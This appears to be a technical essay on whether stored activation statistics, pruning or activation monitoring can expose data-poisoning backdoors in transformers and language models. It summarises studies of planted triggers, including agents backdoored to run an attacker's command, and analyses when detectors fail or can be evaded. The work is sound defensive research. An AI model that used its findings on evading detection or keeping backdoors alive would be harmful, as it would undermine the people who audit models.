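The translation results agree, but the language-modeling results for batch norm contradict each other. On WikiText-103, Shen and colleagues found batch norm much worse than LayerNorm (27.2 against 20.9), while Wang and colleagues, using the same kind of transformer, found it clearly better (17.2 against 20.9). The position of the layers can't explain this, because batch norm did well in both of the 2022 versions. The leak from later words can't explain it either, because the test scores use stored statistics. Wang and colleagues discuss how their diagnosis differs from the earlier one but do not explain the opposite scores.

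For the question of stored statistics, it matters less which group is right, because PowerNorm stores them too. It drops the mean and keeps a running average of each feature's squared values:

ψ² ← (1 − α)ψ² + αq

Here q is the feature's mean square in the current batch, and the layer divides the feature by ψ in both training and inference. In the two-Gaussian example with ρ = 10% and Δ = 4, ψ² would be 2.6 instead of 1. Shen and colleagues' best model on WikiText-103 thus stored a per-feature record of its training data, and so did Wang and colleagues'. Both models outperformed LayerNorm, so a language model can store such a record.

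PowerNorm still relies partly on per-token statistics. Shen and colleagues put a per-token scaling step before it, and when Wang and colleagues removed that step, training on WikiText-103 failed altogether.

The evidence also comes from small experiments. The models had three or six layers, and WikiText-103 contains 100 million tokens, while Zhu and colleagues trained their LLaMA models on 200 billion. Batch norm may work less well on more varied text. On the larger translation dataset, the variance discrepancy in the pre-norm transformer's last batch-norm layer reached 30.1%, and the penalty reduced it only to 12.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the diverse data caused this.

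### Transformers without normalization

Newer designs move even further from stored statistics by computing none at all. Zhu and colleagues replace each normalization layer with Dynamic Tanh:

yᵢ = γᵢ tanh(αxᵢ) + βᵢ

In this formula, α is a learned number, one per layer, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. With α = 0.2, the example token (9, 1, 3, 3) becomes (0.95, 0.20, 0.54, 0.54) before the gain and bias. Each feature's output depends only on that feature's input.

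They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters this way. At every size, the average score on 15 tests was the same as with RMSNorm, and the training loss differed by at most 0.01. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better function and chose the error function, another S-shaped curve. GPT-2 reached a validation loss of 2.94 with this function, equal to LayerNorm's and slightly below Dynamic Tanh's 2.97.

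Zhu and colleagues observed that α behaves somewhat like a statistic. In two vision models, its value closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. They don't show this for language models. Even if it holds there, α is a single number for thousands of features, and it is learned by gradient descent, like the gain.

### Activation values that some checkpoints do store

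Some language-model checkpoints nevertheless contain numbers computed from activations. A defender might mistake three kinds of these numbers for the missing running statistics.

**Constants in place of LayerNorm.** Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from trained GPT-2 models to make their inner workings easier to analyze. Their replacement still subtracts each token's mean but divides by a fixed number, the average of the tokens' standard deviations. They measured this average while fine-tuning the model on web text and froze it when they removed the layer. For the two larger models, they used a running average over batches, much like batch norm. They removed the layers one at a time because removing them all at once ruined the model. The largest model's loss on held-out web text was only 0.03 higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

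These constants are real running statistics, but there are very few of them, and a trigger would barely change them. GPT-2 Small stores 37, three for each of its 12 blocks and one at the end. For a rough calculation, suppose the 768 features of each token have a variance of one, and the trigger raises one feature by four. The token's variance rises by 16/768, or 2%, and its standard deviation by 1%. If the trigger affects 10% of the tokens, the stored average rises by 0.1%, while batch norm's stored variance for that one feature would rise by 144%. The constants also describe the fine-tuning text, so they contain no direct trace of poison from the original training.

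Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove the layers during training instead. Their method begins with ordinary RMSNorm and gradually blends in multiplication by a constant c, until only that remains. To choose c, it keeps running averages of two quantities:

c = average of (‖u‖²/r) / average of ‖u‖²

Here u is the token's vector multiplied by the gain, so c is an average of 1/r weighted toward large vectors. In language models with 1 to 30 million parameters, removing all but the final normalization layer raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%.

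Here too, each layer has only one constant, c. In these experiments, the method also fixed c after the first 5% of training, when the model may not have learned the backdoor yet, whereas batch norm's stored values describe the end of training. c can then be merged into the next layer's weights, after which a defender can't recover it.

**Maxima from 8-bit training.** Developers can speed up training by using 8-bit numbers, but these cover only a narrow range, so the software multiplies each tensor, or array of numbers, by a factor that makes its largest value fit. One method, delayed scaling, derives this factor from the largest absolute values in previous steps. NVIDIA's *Using FP8 with Transformer Engine* describes the history of these maxima as "additional parameters of the FP8 operators". By default, according to NVIDIA's *Common API*, the history covers 1,024 steps and the software uses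 its highest value. NVIDIA also offers current scaling, which uses the current tensor's maximum and needs no history.

Of the three kinds, this history of maximums comes closest to a record of the training data. Rare poisoning hardly moves a mean, but a single triggered token can set a new maximum if the response is strong enough. However, the history keeps only one maximum per tensor for each step, taken over all tokens and features. A text of 4,096 tokens in a model with 4,096 features produces almost 17 million values. Even if they all followed a standard Gaussian distribution, the largest would be around 5.5, so a single triggered value of 4 would not change the maximum.

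The problem is worse with real activations. Baroni and colleagues report that the first token of a text has an unusually high variance in GPT-2, and such tokens could easily set the maximum in every step. A defender also could not tell from a jump in the history which feature or text caused it. If the developer releases the history with the weights, a defender could at most use it to detect an extreme response somewhere in a layer.

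**Scales in compressed models.** Developers also convert finished models to 8-bit numbers to make them cheaper to run. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes a tool called AutoFP8 that can compute fixed scales for the activations, one per tensor. One example measures the activations by running a Llama 3 model on 512 conversations from a public chat dataset. According to a copy of AutoFP8's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the resulting file has an entry named input_scale for each compressed layer. LLM Compressor's *Compression Schemes* describes an alternative that computes new scales for each token at inference and needs no sample texts.

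A fixed scale is a stored activation statistic, and many people can download it with the model. But it describes how the finished model responded to texts chosen by the person compressing it. If those texts don't contain the trigger, the scale resembles a very coarse clean reference, with no record of the poisoned training data to compare it with. A defender with the model and some clean text can get a much more detailed reference by measuring every feature separately.

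## Whether stored statistics would reveal a backdoor in a transformer

A transformer could store a running mean and variance for every feature, but this would help a defender only if backdoors changed those values noticeably. Vision transformers are a natural place to start because they classify the same images as the networks BNP was designed for, but usually have LayerNorm instead of batch norm.

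### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Most versions add a summary token and predict the class from that token's final vector.

Some defenses do much worse on transformers. Abad and colleagues tested Trap and Replace, which draws the backdoor into a small part of the network during training and then replaces that part. On CIFAR-100, it left an average ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with batch norm, and about 51% on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. On MNIST, many defenses reduced clean accuracy far more for the transformer than for the convolutional networks. On ImageNet, however, the transformer combined high accuracy with an ASR near zero when defended by Metasift, which sifts the data before training.

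These results don't show that missing batch-norm statistics cause the gap. Trap and Replace doesn't compare stored statistics with clean ones, and the tests didn't include BNP. Abad and colleagues also ran every defense with its default settings, which developers had mostly chosen for convolutional networks, and they took the gap as a sign of this tuning.

The two kinds of network also differ in how they use an image. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) pretrained all their models on the same large dataset, fine-tuned them on poisoned data, and then deleted random patches from the test images. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, deleting almost half the image lowered the transformer's clean accuracy only slightly but sharply reduced the ASR of a small patch trigger. The convolutional networks lost much more clean accuracy,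 and their backdoors were harder to disrupt. One of them, BiT, uses group normalization, which computes its statistics separately for each image and stores none. Since BiT behaved like the other convolutional networks, normalization is unlikely to explain the difference. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) also reports that heat maps of the regions that influenced a prediction clearly highlighted a pasted trigger in vision transformers but not in convolutional networks.

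Researchers also usually backdoor a vision transformer by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model, whereas they often train small convolutional networks from scratch on the poisoned data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of vision transformer. A poisoning rate of 1% failed to backdoor the two smaller ones, so the experiments used 10% instead. A fair test of normalization would be to train one architecture twice on the same poisoned data and change only the normalization layers.

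### Backdoors as directions

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked inside poisoned ViT-B/16 models with full knowledge of the trigger. They ran pairs of images through each model, one clean and one with the trigger added, and averaged the difference between the two activation vectors:

r = average of (triggered activation − clean activation)

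Adding r to the activations of clean images at one well-chosen layer sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class. To remove the backdoor, the researchers scaled r to length one and changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − rrᵀW

After this change, no layer can write anything along r. The table shows average results, in percent, for the 33 models that started with an ASR of at least 90%.

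| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Recovery accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 64.7 |

This removed every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. The backdoors in these models are therefore quite concentrated, even without batch norm, but they are concentrated in a direction that can combine hundreds of features. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that the representations in a transformer's residual stream need not line up with single neurons, so searching for backdoor neurons is less well founded there than in a convolutional network.

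They don't offer the repair as a defense, because a defender can't compute r without the trigger. They propose a detector that needs only the weights. It multiplies the final layer's weights for each class by the output weights of the first few layers. A large product means that an early layer writes almost directly toward one class, as a shortcut from trigger to label would. The detector adds up the large products for each class and flags the model if the highest total is far enough above the rest. It takes about a minute and easily caught WaNet and BPP, which change images subtly. SSBA was often a borderline case, and the detector missed TrojanNN, which uses a patch. The researchers expect that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

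### A language model that keeps running statistics

Suppose a developer trains an ordinary language model with RMSNorm and also records a running mean and variance for each feature of the residual stream. The model doesn't use these statistics, so it doesn't matter whether it would train well with batch norm. A defender later runs clean text through the model and computes a mismatch score for each feature, as BNP does for channels. The estimates that follow are rough calculations from the two-Gaussian model and don't come from a published source. In them, ρ is the poisoned share of tokens and Δ is the shift caused by the trigger, in standard deviations.

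The poisoned share of the training data can be extremely small. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used for the smallest one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus in most of its experiments. Its largest model, with four billion parameters, still learned the backdoor to some extent at 0.0005%.

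Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so a similar number of poisoned examples can make up a much larger share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger and needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but under 0.1% of the largest.

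The table gives the mismatch score of a feature that shifts on every poisoned token, assuming that the record covers all the training data equally and that poisoned and clean examples are equally long.

| Poisoned share ρ | Corresponds to | Δ = 4 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 30 | Δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00016% | 250 documents, 13 billion parameters | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00006 |
| 0.0035% | 250 documents, 600 million parameters | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
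| 0.05% | 50 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 0.00002 | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 100 million of 100 billion tokens | 0.00007 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 0.08 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With a million independent clean tokens, measurement error would give a healthy feature an average score of 10⁻⁶, and the highest of 4,096 healthy features would score about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A backdoor feature with Δ = 4 in the 13-billion-parameter model would score almost 50,000 times lower than that highest healthy score. To reduce the error enough, the defender would need nearly 50 billion clean tokens, close to a fifth of the model's training data.

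More clean text would help only if it had the same mix of topics, languages and formats as the training data. If a feature's variance is 1% lower on the defender's text than on the training text, the feature scores 0.000025 without any poisoning. For the 13-billion-parameter model, only the score in the Δ = 100 column is higher than this, and only slightly.

A backdoor is much easier to detect at a poisoned share of 5%. A feature with Δ = 4 scores 0.08, while even a 50% difference in variance between the two sets of clean text scores only 0.036. Stored statistics could plausibly expose a backdoor from a small, heavily poisoned fine-tuning set, provided the trigger affects most tokens in the poisoned examples.

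### Most tokens are not the trigger

Averaging over tokens dilutes a short trigger, just as averaging over locations dilutes a small one in an image. Each poisoned pretraining document used by Souly and colleagues begins with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish. A feature that detects the trigger itself may respond only on the trigger's tokens.

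If the trigger is three tokens long, 250 documents contain 750 trigger tokens, 1/560 of the 420,000 in the table. With the same Δ, the score falls by a factor of 560², or about 300,000. The dilution also affects fine-tuning. If 5% of the examples are poisoned and each has 300 tokens, a three-token trigger makes up 0.05% of all tokens, and the score for Δ = 4 drops from 0.08 to 0.00002.

Other features may stay active for as long as the planted behavior lasts. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied this in the Gaperon models, which have one, eight and 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining, so that three Latin words make the model switch from English to French or German. The researchers ran each model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one internal activation with its value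 from a run with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Information about the trigger formed at the trigger's tokens, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

They then looked for the attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the switch. Of the top ten, three to six were also among the top ten for ordinary French or German text, depending on the model and language. Random choice would rarely produce even one match. The trigger seems to activate components that the model already uses to write in another language.

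Dilution affects such features less, but a defender would find them harder to recognize as suspicious. If 1% of the training text is German and the poison adds 0.00016%, a feature for German has the same statistics as it would in a clean model trained on very slightly more German text. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that defenses based on unusual activations miss backdoors planted in pretraining. Their evidence covers one benign behavior in one model family, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

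### The record forgets faster than the model

A running average that forgets old batches, as batch norm's does, would often contain little or no poison. Pythia, another model family that Souly and colleagues used, trains on batches of about two million tokens. At that batch size, the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 124,000 batches, and a poisoned document would appear about once every 500. At PyTorch's default setting, 90% of the stored value comes from the last 22 batches, which have about a 4% chance of containing a poisoned document. With Keras' slower average, the same share comes from the last 230 batches, and the chance rises to 37%.

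The backdoor can last much longer than its trace in the running averages. In one Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues inserted five fully poisoned batches after batch 142,000, then trained on clean data for the final thousand or so batches. The attack success rate decreased only slowly over those clean batches. By the end, even the slower of the two running averages would have given everything before them a combined weight of 0.00005.

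Developers then train a language model further to turn it into an assistant or agent. Hu and colleagues trained their poisoned models on clean data in three such stages: imitation of good answers, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", their largest model produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. A record kept throughout this training would describe the clean data of the final stage, even though the backdoor still worked.

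Clean training can also remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct close to zero. The absence of a mismatch therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor still works.

Averaging all batches equally would keep the influence of early poisoned examples in the record, but it would also keep activations from when the network was barely trained, which would create large mismatches in every feature. It would be better to save a separate record at the end of each training stage. The record of a small fine-tuning stage would then be the most useful, but the average would have to update quickly enough for such a short stage. In batches of 32, a thousand examples make only 31 updates, so with Keras' default momentum, 73% of the stored value would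 still come from earlier training.

### When many features share the signal

BNP examines one channel at a time, so it can miss a shift spread across many features. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by four standard deviations along a direction that combines 100 features equally. Each feature shifts by 4/√100, or 0.4, standard deviations. If 5% of the data is poisoned, each feature scores 0.0002, compared with 0.08 for a single feature that shifts by the full four. The increase in each feature's variance, which accounts for most of BNP's score when the shift is large, almost disappears.

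The neurons inside an MLP might be easier to examine, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which somewhat encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles during training. Recording their pre-activations would be closer to what batch norm does in a convolutional network. But a backdoor may not be confined to a few neurons.

The defender could also look at all the means together. In the two-group model, the difference between the stored and the clean mean vector is

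μₛ − μ = ρr,

where r is the average change caused by the trigger. This is the same direction that Karayalçin and colleagues computed from pairs of images, only now the defender gets it without knowing the trigger.

How well this works depends on ρ. With 4,096 independent features and a million clean tokens, the measurement error in the mean vector has a length of about √(4,096/1,000,000), or 0.064. At ρ = 5% and Δ = 4, the signal has a length of 0.2, so the estimated direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true one (1 is a perfect match). At ρ = 0.1%, the similarity falls to 0.06, and the estimate is useless. This calculation treats the stored mean as exact, but in practice it would be noisy too, and any difference between the defender's text and the training text would also change the estimated direction.

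Researchers could test the idea on vision transformers by keeping a running mean while they train on images, 5% or 10% of which are poisoned. They could then compare the resulting direction with the one computed from the trigger.

### Activations are not two neat bell curves

The evidence on whether triggered text forms its own cluster is mixed. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examined a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. Triggered inputs lay outside the normal data. They formed complicated shapes in the middle layers, and in the last layer the inputs for different backdoors formed one cluster. This supports the premise that triggers cause a shift, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the maps can't show the size of Δ for any single feature.

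*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for backdoors that make Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. The trigger made the model process a harmful request much like a harmless one. A running mean describes activations on clean text overall, and the triggered activations do not necessarily differ from those, even though they differ from the activations of other harmful requests. The two findings may differ because the planted behaviors differ. *Backdoor Collapse* studied a backdoor that adds a word to the start of an answer, which the model would rarely do on clean text.

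The distribution of clean activations can also make a backdoor harder to detect. In the calculations above, measurement error gives a healthy Gaussian feature an average score of 1/n for n clean tokens. For other distributions, the error in the variance alone contributes about (κ − 1)/(4n), where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized values. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with more extreme values. A feature that is 0 on 99% of tokens and either 10 or −10 on the rest has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 100, so its average score from error is about 25/n. A million clean tokens therefore give about the same precision for this feature as 40,000 would for a Gaussian one. A trigger that pushes this feature to 10 is also hard to distinguish from the feature's ordinary responses.

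### Recording extremes instead of averages

8-bit training stores only one maximum per tensor, but a developer could also keep one for each feature. Unlike an average, a per-feature maximum would preserve a single strong response. For a Gaussian feature, the largest of 260 billion clean values would be about 6.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the trigger raises the feature by four standard deviations on all 420,000 poisoned tokens, the largest poisoned value would be about 8.7 standard deviations above the mean, exceeding the clean maximum. If it raises the feature on only 750 trigger tokens, the largest poisoned value would be about 7.2, barely above the clean maximum.

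A count of extreme values would show the difference more clearly. In the same example, about 260 clean tokens would exceed six standard deviations, compared with about 9,600 of the 420,000 poisoned ones. The total would be nearly 40 times the clean count, while the variance would hardly change. But if only the 750 trigger tokens shift, they would add 17 to the count, about the size of its random variation.

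Wu and colleagues offer some evidence from image classifiers that triggers produce extreme values. They gave each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images, found the k images that activated each neuron most strongly, and calculated what share of those had the trigger. In networks trained with a 1% poisoning rate, the highest share in each layer broadly tracked the attack's success across architectures. However, half of the test images had the trigger, which weakens this evidence. Training data with very little poison would have many more clean examples for each triggered one, and any of them could rank among the top k.

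The defender would also need to know how often clean text produces extreme values. In the Gaussian example, the stored count corresponds to one extreme value in 26 million tokens. A million clean tokens would be too few to tell, since the defender would expect to see no extreme values even at the stored rate. In 100 million clean tokens, they would expect about four, so finding none would start to look suspicious. That is far less text than the variance would require, although picking one suspicious feature out of thousands would take more text.

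The advantage disappears with heavier tails. For a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, the largest clean value would be around 18 standard deviations, well above the largest poisoned value of about 13. Roughly 27 million clean tokens would exceed six standard deviations, and the poison would add about 12,000, or 0.05%. Detection in real language models is likely to be at least this difficult, because some features reach enormous values on the first token of almost every text. Rare but harmless material, such as corrupted files, unusual scripts or long strings of repeated characters, could also set a maximum or raise a count. Unstable moments early in training could do the same, and starting the record later to avoid them would miss the poison from that period.

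A developer could avoid some of these problems by storing each feature's highest values together with the training texts that produced them. A person or another model could then search the texts for a recurring odd phrase. This would help the developer check the training data, but a defender who receives only the finished model couldn't create such a record.

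## Clean text as the reference

A defender who receives only a finished language model can run clean text through it and measure each neuron's mean, variance and range. This gives the clean-data statistics that BNP uses, μ and σ², but not the μₛ and σₛ² it compares them with, which batch norm would have recorded from the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

Measuring more clean text doesn't recover the stored mean, which would have been μ + ρΔ. Clean text can be used to estimate μ, but not ρ or Δ. A neuron that never responded to the trigger during training and one that shifted by 100 standard deviations in response to it can produce identical values on every clean text. The defender therefore has to assume something about how backdoor neurons behave on clean text, or find out in some other way what the model does when the trigger is present.

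### Pruning neurons that stay quiet

The oldest assumption is that backdoor neurons stay inactive until the trigger appears. *Fine-Pruning* relied on it in 2018, first removing the neurons that were least active on clean inputs. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so pruning them changed nothing. The next ones responded only to the trigger, and pruning them sharply reduced the attack success rate (ASR). After that, pruning removed neurons that the network needed for its normal task.

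The researchers pruned only the last convolutional layer and had to remove between 68% and 82% of its neurons before the backdoor failed. When they stopped pruning after clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

If a neuron in a face-recognition network stays inactive on a good sample of faces, it can probably be removed, because the network has only one narrow task. This inference is weaker for a language model, which has so many tasks that no sample covers them all.

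Suppose neuron A responds to Welsh and neuron B to a trigger. Each takes a value of about 5 on that text and otherwise fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a million tokens of English, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, so no statistic from this sample can distinguish them. Pruning both disables the backdoor but also damages the model's Welsh, and a test on English text won't show the damage. If 1% of the sample is Welsh, neuron A's mean rises to 0.05 and its variance to 0.26, while B's values stay the same. B now has a lower mean and variance than A, but so does every neuron that responds to something missing from the sample, such as Icelandic or chess notation.

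A more representative sample of clean text can even protect a backdoor that reuses the model's existing components. In the models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, the trigger activated some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. If the sample contains no German, those heads look idle, and pruning them harms the model's German along with the backdoor. Adding German text makes the heads look useful, so the defender keeps them and the backdoor survives.

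A quiet neuron is also harder to define. A dormant ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero, but the MLPs of most current language models multiply two projections of the same vector. Only one projection passes through a nonlinear function, so the product can be negative and is rarely exactly zero. The defender could rank neurons by their average absolute activation, but a neuron with small activations and large output weights may still matter.

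### Pruning results for language models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, tested fine-pruning as a baseline for their own method on four language models with up to seven billion parameters. Their other baselines included ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and Wanda, a compression method that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input on sample text and removes the weights with the smallest products.

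The table averages the ASR, in percent, over the four models. CBA is an attack whose trigger has several parts.

| Task and attack | No defense | Wanda | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, CBA | 93.5 | 83.5 | 93.4 | 40.2 |
| Movie reviews, four other attacks | 91.2 | 59.3 | 13.1 | 34.5 |
| Chat, three attacks | 43.1 | 27.2 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

Fine-pruning lowered the ASR in every case, but over a third of the attacks on movie reviews still worked. It includes a fine-tuning step, so with equal amounts of retraining it shouldn't do much worse than fine-tuning alone. It did do much worse against the four attacks other than CBA, which suggests that the two baselines retrained the models differently. Only the CBA results clearly suggest that pruning itself helped. The same pattern appeared on a second dataset, in which texts are classified by emotion.

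Three of the four other attacks (BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT) edit the model's weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Even a complete record of the activations during training would contain no trace of them, so a defender who has only clean text is no worse off than one who has that record.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tests the pruning of attention heads in BERT, an older and much smaller transformer that classifies text but doesn't write it. The method that worked best against one trigger, an unusual sentence structure, measures how strongly the error on clean text depends on each head's weights. It removes the heads that matter least, which can include heads that are active on clean text, until accuracy falls below 85%, and then retrains the model.

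After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger made the model label 41.73% of negative reviews as positive. Pruning reduced this to 31.71%, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning reduced it to 33.35% (±3.86 points). When the trigger was a writing style, the best pruning method reached 28.11% and the higher learning rate 28.22%. Removing the heads with the lowest variance, which comes closest to pruning quiet neurons, did worse against both triggers (37.35% and 33.01%). The defender also had over 60,000 clean training examples, far more than most defenses assume.

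*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports much better results, but the method doesn't prune quiet neurons. It searches for a substitute trigger and so obtains the activations that clean text can't provide. The method targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the defender needs 50 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

1. Put three exclamation marks in front of the harmful requests. Swap tokens until the model's output probabilities resemble those for harmless requests, and keep the strings that often produce harmful answers.
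2. Measure each neuron's mean activation on all the requests without a string, and on the harmful requests with one.
3. Find the neurons whose mean rises sharply or changes sign, and multiply their weights by a small factor (the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.1).

This weakened only about 0.1% of the neurons. Across five models and four attacks, the average ASR fell from 65.18% to 2.90% with the substitute triggers and 2.52% with the original ones. Wanda left an ASR of 29.86%, and Chapagain and colleagues' gradient method left 31.09%.

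The method had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the real trigger's success rate, which a defender wouldn't know. Most of the strings were gibberish that didn't resemble the trigger, and searches of this kind can also find strings that make models without a backdoor comply with harmful requests. Finding one therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. But the repair also stopped the original triggers, so the strings and the triggers probably act through some of the same neurons.

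### Flagging unusual activations in use

Once the model is in use, the attacker has to send the trigger, which gives the defender triggered activations to compare with the clean ones. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to defend BERT classifiers. It measures each neuron's mean and standard deviation on clean text. For every new input, it computes the share of neurons that lie within three standard deviations of their clean mean, and flags the input if that share is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that 20% of clean inputs are flagged. In flagged inputs, it clips each activation to a range that is as narrow as possible without losing much accuracy on clean text.

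The version of BERT they used has 12 blocks with 768 features each, or 9,216 values per input. If these were independent and Gaussian, about 25 would fall outside their range by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. A trigger that pushed another 50 out of range would then be easy to notice. In practice, features vary together, and an unusual topic can push many of them out at once.

Yi and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on four datasets, with 20% of the training data poisoned. On average, a randomly chosen triggered input looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 95.80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After clipping, the average ASR was 23.90%, compared with 71.23% for the better of two defenses that delete suspicious words. Clean accuracy was 93.10%, about one percentage point below that of models without a backdoor. Rare words were the easiest triggers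 to neutralize, with an ASR of 6% to 19% after clipping. A biblical writing style, used as a trigger, still worked on 58% of movie reviews after clipping.

In another test, the attacker also trained the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. Recovery accuracy on movie reviews fell from 81% to 75% for rare-word triggers and from 57% to 44% for triggers that used an unusual sentence structure. The defense still worked to some extent because certain neurons took unusual values even though the attacker had reduced the overall distance.

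*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) detects suspicious inputs by their distance from clean features and by how their features change between layers. It then uses those inputs, in place of a record of the poisoned data, to repair the model by training a copy to give different outputs from the original on them.

A classifier makes one decision per input, while a language model makes one per token. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of tokens, independently of each other, will raise at least one false alarm in 39% of 500-token answers. Clipping can also alter a clean token, which then becomes part of the input for every later token. The clean ranges also have to be wider, because the same model writes poems, code and German.

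A trigger that makes the model process a harmful request like a harmless one may not produce unusual values. To notice the trigger, the defender would have to compare the request with other harmful requests.

### Choosing what to measure

The number of different texts matters more than the number of tokens. If one text in a thousand is Welsh, a random sample of 512 texts has a 60% chance of containing none, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Longer texts barely help, because the extra tokens are mostly in the same language and on the same topic. A sample chosen for variety needs fewer texts than a random one to cover the same range.

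The defender also has to decide which token positions to include. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens but takes the value 100 on the first token of every text. In texts of 512 tokens, including the first token raises the standard deviation from 1 to 4.5. A range of three standard deviations then extends about 13.6 either side of the mean, so a trigger that raises the feature by 10 goes undetected. If the defender leaves out the first token or measures it separately, the range extends only 3 either side, and the same shift falls well outside it.

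Other positions are worth separating too. In the largest model that Lasnier and colleagues studied, information about the trigger formed within the first four to seven layers, about as early as in the smaller models. A defender looking for neurons that recognize the trigger should therefore include early layers and every position in the prompt. Neurons that produce the planted behavior may activate only during the answer.

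Treating each neuron separately misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they almost always rise and fall together. A trigger that sets one to 2 and the other to −2 keeps both within three standard deviations, although clean text would practically never produce this pair of values. A joint measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance, can detect it:

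M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the vector of activations, μ is its mean on clean text, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. For the two neurons, M² is 800, compared with an average of 2 on clean text.

Estimating Σ needs much more data. For 4,096 features, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the defender can't invert an estimate made from fewer tokens than features. With n independent tokens, new clean text looks too distant by a factor of roughly n/(n − 4,096), which is 1.7 for 10,000 tokens and 1.04 for 100,000.

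A joint measure can also hide a strong response in a single neuron. If one uncorrelated feature shifts by four standard deviations, M² rises by 16, but on clean text M² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90. Yi and colleagues compared their count of unusual neurons with a method that measures how far the whole feature vector is from clean data. Their count averaged 95.80% and the distance method 86.09%, although the distance method did better in three of the 16 tests.

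### Text that the model writes itself

A defender with no suitable text could use the model to generate some. Developers faced a similar problem when compressing models without the original training data. For image classifiers, Yin and colleagues generated images from the stored batch-norm statistics. Language models can generate text directly, without such statistics. LLM-QAT, a compression method that researchers at Meta published in 2023, trains the compressed model on text generated by the original. Such text can also cover languages and topics that the defender didn't think of.

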